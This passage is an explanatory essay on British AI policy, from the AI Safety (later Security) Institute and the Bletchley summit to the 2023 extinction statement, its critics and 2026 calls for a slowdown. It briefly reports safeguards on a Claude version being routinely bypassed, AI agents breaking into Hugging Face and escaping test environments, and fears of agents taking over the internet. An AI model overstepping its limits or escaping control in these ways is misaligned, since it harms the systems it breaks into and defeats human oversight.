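His new post came with far less power than he had recommended. The taskforce could not summon anybody or slow anything down, and it could test a model only if the company agreed.

### What "early or priority access" meant

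On 12 June Sunak told a technology conference in London that the three companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. If TIME's account is right, this promise was the meeting's clearest result, and Britain was the first country to get one.

Officials first asked the companies for their models' weights, which would have let testers study the inside of a model rather than only send it questions and read the answers. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property and other governments would have asked for them too. Officials found that they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake.

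When testers use a chat interface, the model stays on the company's computers, so staff could watch the government's questions and adjust the model to pass. Under a compromise, the companies agreed not to log the tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers typed in nothing classified. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the body that grew out of the taskforce, told TIME that testers could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. A model that gives expert help with the first can do the same with the second.

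### Bletchley Park

The government announced the summit on 7 June, while Sunak was visiting Washington. The FT reported that China was likely to be excluded, since Downing Street spoke of inviting "like-minded countries". Sunak bristled when a reporter asked whether a midsize country could lead the debate, and said that Britain was "the natural place to lead the conversation". He also claimed that only Britain and the EU had held such talks with the companies, though the White House had hosted Altman, Amodei and the heads of Google and Microsoft on 4 May.

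The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. According to TIME, delegates from 27 governments attended, including China's. The FT's forecast was wrong about the guest list, but China did not join the agreement on testing that a smaller group of countries reached on the second day.

The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* counted that agreement among the summit's main achievements. Developers would submit new models to governments for testing. The countries also signed a declaration that AI had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", a phrase that Ilott and Leung recalled a year later in *Our First Year*. Perrigo (2023) wrote in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* that "details were light" on the promise of early access.

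Britain would probably have held the summit without the Downing Street meeting. If Sunak invited the executives to the summit on 24 May, as TIME reported, he had started planning it before they met.

### The institute's work and its new name

At Bletchley, Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute. Its staff test whether models can help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and whether they could escape their makers' control. By January 2025 they had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute's American counterpart, founded at the same time, had about a tenth of its budget.

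British and American testers found that people could "routinely" get around the safeguards in a version of Claude. But the institute often kept its results secret, and outsiders could not tell whether companies acted on them. The institute also could not certify a model as safe. Irving told TIME that the science of testing was too weak to rule out every risk, and that only the companies could run some of the necessary experiments.

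On 14 February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, but the institute kept its work on weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control. Fortune's headline, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025), therefore overstated the change.

The institute had its most prominent success in 2026. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos because of its hacking ability, and the institute was the only non-American body given access to judge its safety. Within a week the institute publicly warned that Mythos could break into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure. This is good evidence that the voluntary arrangement can work, at least when a company wants the test done.

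### Still no AI law

In November 2023 Jonathan Camrose, then the minister for AI, told an FT conference that Britain would not pass an AI law "in the short term". But by the following spring officials had begun drafting one for the most powerful systems, according to Bloomberg sources cited in GZERO Media's *The UK is plotting to regulate AI*. Sunak lost the election that summer before any such law was passed. The winning Labour Party had promised "binding regulation" for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models.

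Labour has not introduced that law. In December 2025 the technology minister told lawmakers that she expected no general AI bill in the next session of Parliament (Hersey, 2025, *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill*). In June 2026 the government told the House of Lords that most AI should be regulated "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, 2026), which was also the white paper's approach.

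The FT reported in spring 2026 that technology ministers were resisting a plan to bring British rules closer to the EU's. The plan would let Britain adopt EU laws without a full vote in Parliament, according to Chandler (2026), in *UK Tech Ministers Opposing Government Plans to Align with EU AI Rules*. A person briefed on the discussions told the FT that "the biggest concern by far is AI regulation," as quoted in City AM's *Starmer’s Europe reset risks strangling UK AI sector with EU regulation*. The same person credited Britain's "more laissez-faire approach" with attracting investment, although officials had criticised the Americans for a similar attitude three years earlier.

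Pressure for a law grew in autumn 2026, after the break-ins by AI agents that summer and reports of more attacks on government bodies. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) called this an overstatement, because a developer who trains on unlicensed work could be sued by the owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime. Copyright law also doesn't affect models trained abroad, which include most of those that worry the government. On 12 October, in a speech titled *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

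That month the government did seek new powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister, later acknowledged that the bill did not fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

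In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined the remaining gaps. The committee praised the institute but stressed that it is not a regulator. Companies do not have to show it a model before release, report incidents to it or act when it disagrees with their own safety assessments. The committee wanted the law to provide powers to access models and to restrict or halt their use.

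Burnham put international agreement first. On 30 November he told MPs he would seek a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries, covering human oversight, incident reports, independent testing and the direction of research. He hopes the countries will agree to it in November 2027 and has given no date for a British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

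On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). His main worry was that companies would respond by withholding their best models from Britain. Officials also feared that the institute could lose its early access if a new regulator were created, according to a Guardian report cited in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026).

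There is some evidence against the first fear. Altman raised the same possibility in the EU in 2023, and OpenAI still sells its models there under a much stricter law. But Britain is a smaller market, so a company would lose less by leaving. The fear about early access is harder to dismiss, because a company could end a voluntary arrangement without giving up any British customers. A law requiring access would remove that option for any company that wanted to keep selling in Britain. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, made a similar point when he replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in the country.

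## What did the extinction statement of 30 May claim, and do the criticisms of it hold?

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a 22-word sentence on 30 May 2023, six days after meeting Sunak: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research and advocacy non-profit, wrote the sentence and published it as the *Statement on AI Risk*.

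The sentence is about priorities. It gives no probability of extinction, no date, no account of how it would happen and no remedy. Someone could therefore sign it while thinking extinction very unlikely. Suppose a pandemic that would kill 80 million people has a 10 per cent chance of happening this century. The expected number of deaths is 10 per cent of 80 million, or 8 million. A 0.1 per cent chance of losing all 8 billion people alive gives the same figure, so a signatory who thought extinction that unlikely would still have a reason to rank the two risks together.

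Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, deliberately kept the sentence short. He told the New York Times that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message (Roose, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, 2023). Few people at the leading laboratories had signed the pause letter in March, which asked for one definite thing. The heads of those laboratories did sign the new statement, but because it asked for nothing definite, nobody could later accuse them of breaking it.

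Hendrycks also wanted to show that worry about AI was common. He called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. In its announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the Center said it hoped to move the subject into the "overton window", the range of opinions people can voice without being dismissed as cranks.

Not everyone who signed the statement believed that AI could cause human extinction. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, signed it but explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not. He had read the statement as comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". The headlines surprised him, and he decided he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction".

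### Who signed, and what the FT printed

More than 350 people had signed the statement by the time it came out. The Center first showed it to a few prominent scientists, including Hinton. It then reached the laboratories, where some employees signed. Other signatories included Bengio, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, two senior Microsoft executives, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. Several professors at Chinese universities, the climate scientist Alan Robock and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben also signed.

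LeCun did not sign the statement. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), none of the leaders of Meta, his employer, signed it either.

The FT covered the statement the same day. Criddle (2023), in *AI executives warn its threat to humanity rivals ‘pandemics and nuclear war’*, quoted the last four words of her headline from the statement, but "rivals" was the FT's own word and goes further than the text. It compares the size of the dangers, while the signatories had compared only how much attention they deserve. But the Center invited this reading by heading its press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". Roose wrote "on a par with" in the New York Times, and Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*, used almost the same phrase in Fortune.

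The New York Times had the fuller report. Roose interviewed Hendrycks, noted that LeCun had not signed, and gave a paragraph to sceptics who thought AI was too immature to pose an existential threat. He also observed that researchers who predict great disruption sometimes don't explain how it would happen. Criddle took her Hendrycks quotation from the New York Times, with credit, and quoted nobody who disagreed with the statement. She did mention criticism of the pause letter, and also mentioned more immediate harms such as misinformation, bias and lost jobs.

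The FT published criticism in its opinion pages over the following weeks. The columnist Robert Shrimsley made fun of the signatories, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, warned lawmakers against taking their lead from company heads.

### Was it marketing, or a bid for friendly rules?

Brian Merchant, a Los Angeles Times columnist, had argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI's power was good marketing for a man in Altman's position. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) included his remark and a more specific criticism from the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz. Kantrowitz suspected that AI executives might be following Facebook and other social media companies, which had asked for regulation and so gained a say when politicians wrote the laws. He also complained that the Center's funding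 was opaque. The Center did not immediately answer the newspaper's question about it.

Schaake made a similar argument in her FT article *We need to keep CEOs away from AI regulation*. She suggested that the executives' real goal may have been to frame how people think about rules for AI. She compared them to a bank chief telling Congress that finance is too complex for lawmakers, so banks should write their own rules against money laundering.

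This is a fair reason to discount the company heads' signatures. OpenAI had already lobbied the EU for lighter rules, and the licences Altman wanted would have been harder on new rivals than on OpenAI. But commercial motives explain little about why the academics signed. Hinton had just resigned from Google, and McKibben and Robock had no AI products to sell. Those who refused to sign could have had commercial motives too. Meta was giving researchers the weights of its language models, a practice that strict licensing might have ended.

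A self-interested warning can also be true. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, a collection of British academics' comments, the computing professor Martyn Thomas told reporters to be alert for "anti-competitive special pleading". In the same comment he wrote that it was prudent to treat superintelligent machines as a threat to human existence. Altman has at least been consistent, though he gave up nothing by repeating his view. Asked in October 2025 whether he still considered superintelligence the greatest threat to mankind's existence, he answered "Yes", according to *AI Industry Leaders*, a list of quotations from the campaign group ControlAI.

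### Did it draw attention away from present harms?

Several of the academics who commented in May 2023 thought the statement was a distraction. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, told the Science Media Centre that talk of superintelligence shifted blame from the people who build AI to AI itself, just as governments were drafting rules. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist, pointed to systems in policing and job interviews that were already inaccurate and prejudiced. In June an editorial in Nature called stories about existential risk "fearmongering". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial to answer it.

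Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made the most careful version of this complaint in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They thought most signatories believed that runaway AI would need a scientific breakthrough nobody could yet foresee. If so, they argued, people should give more weight to closer risks, such as rising inequality and the use of AI by power-hungry governments. The argument depends on the breakthrough being far off, which Hinton doubted. It also depends on how long preparations take. Hendrycks pointed out that the public had ignored pandemics until Covid arrived, when it was late to start building institutions.

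The Center for AI Safety replied that the two sets of worries often have the same solutions. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #9* gave legal liability as an example. If developers had to pay for the harm their systems cause, they would have a reason to prevent those systems from infringing copyright and from helping with chemical weapons. The Center had taken the proposal from the AI Now Institute, which is concerned mainly with present harms.

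Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether stories about extinction make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, and nobody took part twice. The 10,800 participants were 3,000 Americans in the first experiment, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

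One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as an existential risk. Another group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The two researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' texts would differ in content more than in tone. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. In the second, they rated how likely the harm was within ten years and how great its impact would be if it came. In the third, they rated all three.

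Headlines about extinction raised readers' ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted readers from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
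| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the 69 effects existed, testing for them at the usual threshold of 5 per cent would produce three or four false positives on average.

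Only the first change in the table passes that threshold, and it is a rise. The only fall, in the second experiment, narrowly misses the threshold, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce that fall. People also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. So reading about extinction does not seem to make people stop worrying about bias or lost jobs, at least in the short run.

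The critics were mainly worried about governments, though, and an experiment on newspaper readers cannot show how governments divide their money and time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes the same distinction. A legislator may worry equally about extinction and hiring software and still have time for only one hearing. The evidence from governments is mixed. The EU put duties for both kinds of risk into one law, while Britain's AI Security Institute dropped its work on bias and kept its work on loss of control.

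Some campaigners had the opposite worry, that talk of extinction moves too few people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They suggested that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to connect extinction with their own lives. That fits the ratings in the Zurich experiments, but public and congressional outrage surged after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning of doom in September 2026.

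### Why did they keep building it?

Shrimsley and Schaake both objected that the signatories were appealing for help as if they were powerless, when they could slow down or pause the work themselves. Shrimsley made the point satirically in his FT column, *Don’t blame us for AI’s threat to humanity, we’re just the technologists*. He imagined an AI asking its makers, in their last seconds, why they had carried on, and the makers replying, "We signed a statement." He also wrote that amateur inventors in potting sheds across England mostly manage to work out for themselves that a machine which might burn the house down is a bad idea.

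The usual reply is that no company can solve the problem alone. Suppose the head of a company believes that the chance of disaster is 10 per cent if every company keeps building, 9 per cent if only theirs stops, and 2 per cent if they all stop. Stopping alone would lower the risk by one percentage point and put the company out of business, while a general halt would lower it by eight. Someone who believed this could sincerely want a general halt and keep building until there was one.

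The Center for AI Safety accepted that competition was a real problem but thought the companies exaggerated it. It cited an analogy by the researcher Katja Grace, in which people stand on thin ice with treasure on the far shore. Anyone who sprints may fall through, so even a selfish person should walk. Likewise, a company head who really believes that AI could kill everyone would be risking his own life by racing.

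By this reasoning, a company can be excused for not stopping alone only if it works hard for an agreement that would also bind its rivals. The signatories did poorly by that standard in 2023. Altman had suggested licences and an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but OpenAI was arguing against the rules closest to adoption. Shrimsley and Schaake were largely right on this point.

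### Where was the evidence?

Nello Cristianini, an AI professor at the University of Bath, noted that the statement gave no scenario in which 8 billion people die. He told the Science Media Centre that unemployment, misinformation and discrimination would not kill everyone, and he thought that anyone who saw how AI could cause extinction should describe it. When senators asked Altman twice for his worst case, he answered only that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world".

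He was right about the text. The Center listed eight kinds of risk elsewhere on its website, including AI-designed chemical weapons and systems that evolve beyond human control, but a list of dangers is not an argument that any of them would kill everyone. Thomas argued that unless we can prove that superintelligent aliens with internet access could not wipe us out, we should treat equivalent machines as a threat. That standard is too weak, because nobody can prove most imaginable disasters impossible, and they cannot all be global priorities.

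The signatures themselves are weak evidence. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. These researchers know how the systems work, but nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, answered in *Existential risk I don't get it* that new technologies always cause panic, and that people once feared lifts would give them brain fever. Such examples leave out the warnings that came true, and Ng admitted that this wave of fear was unusual because prominent scientists were behind it.

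In 2023 Tony Cohn, a professor at Leeds, pointed out that AI systems were bad at making complex plans and that humans set their goals, which he called "a strong safeguard". Humans had also given a task to the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026, but this did not restrain them. The break-in is evidence that people can temporarily lose control of AI systems, but the claim that this could lead to extinction still rests on argument.

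### From a sentence to a slowdown

Sunak shared the statement online and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully" at it. The Center for AI Safety also cited a White House research plan that mentioned existential risk, but Lazar and colleagues referred to such a document on the day the statement appeared, so the statement cannot have led to the plan.

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published a statement that, unlike the 30 May statement, included a remedy. Its signatories asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories at the launch, including Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.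 The total later passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

None of the three company heads who signed in 2023 is on the institute's list of notable signatories (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Russell, who signed both statements, said the new one was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", since it only required adequate safety measures. His description fits the first condition but not the second, which would let the public refuse a system that scientists considered safe.

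The institute also published an American poll. Max Tegmark, its president, said that 95 per cent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. He apparently got this figure by counting everyone except the 5 per cent who supported unregulated development. A smaller majority, 64 per cent, wanted superintelligence delayed until scientists agree that it is safe.

In 2026 company heads began to ask for a slowdown themselves. In July senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement in which they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone and asked the government to support a global effort. In August OpenAI said it would slow work on its model Astra because of its hacking ability. On 12 September Amodei published an essay that went further than the 2023 statement. "We must slow the pace," he wrote (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs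 call for slowdown in AI development*). He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed with him the same day.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) described the steps in Amodei's plan. Outside evaluators would get offices, badges and laptops inside the companies so they could watch safety work as employees do. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Altman promised OpenAI would follow. Democratic countries would help the companies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The hardest step was a worldwide "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, which Amodei compared to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers.

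The new proposals revived the old suspicion. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei was trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. But this time the companies had promised something outsiders could check. By late September OpenAI was pausing training for the second time after its agents had again escaped a test environment, according to a headline beside Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

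On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable, and they asked to represent subscribers across the country. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported for the Associated Press that the subscribers did not object to a company slowing down on its own. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, shared the fear of extinction voiced in 2023, saying that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies controlled its safety.

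The suit bears directly on the companies' excuse for continuing to build, which was that slowing down alone was futile. The plaintiffs replied that it was illegal for the companies to slow down together. Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for safety talks, while Altman thought the work could start without one. Much of the case depends on whether executives who publicly endorse a rival's essay have made an agreement in the legal sense. Congress could remove the problem by imposing the same limits on every company, but Trump had rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".
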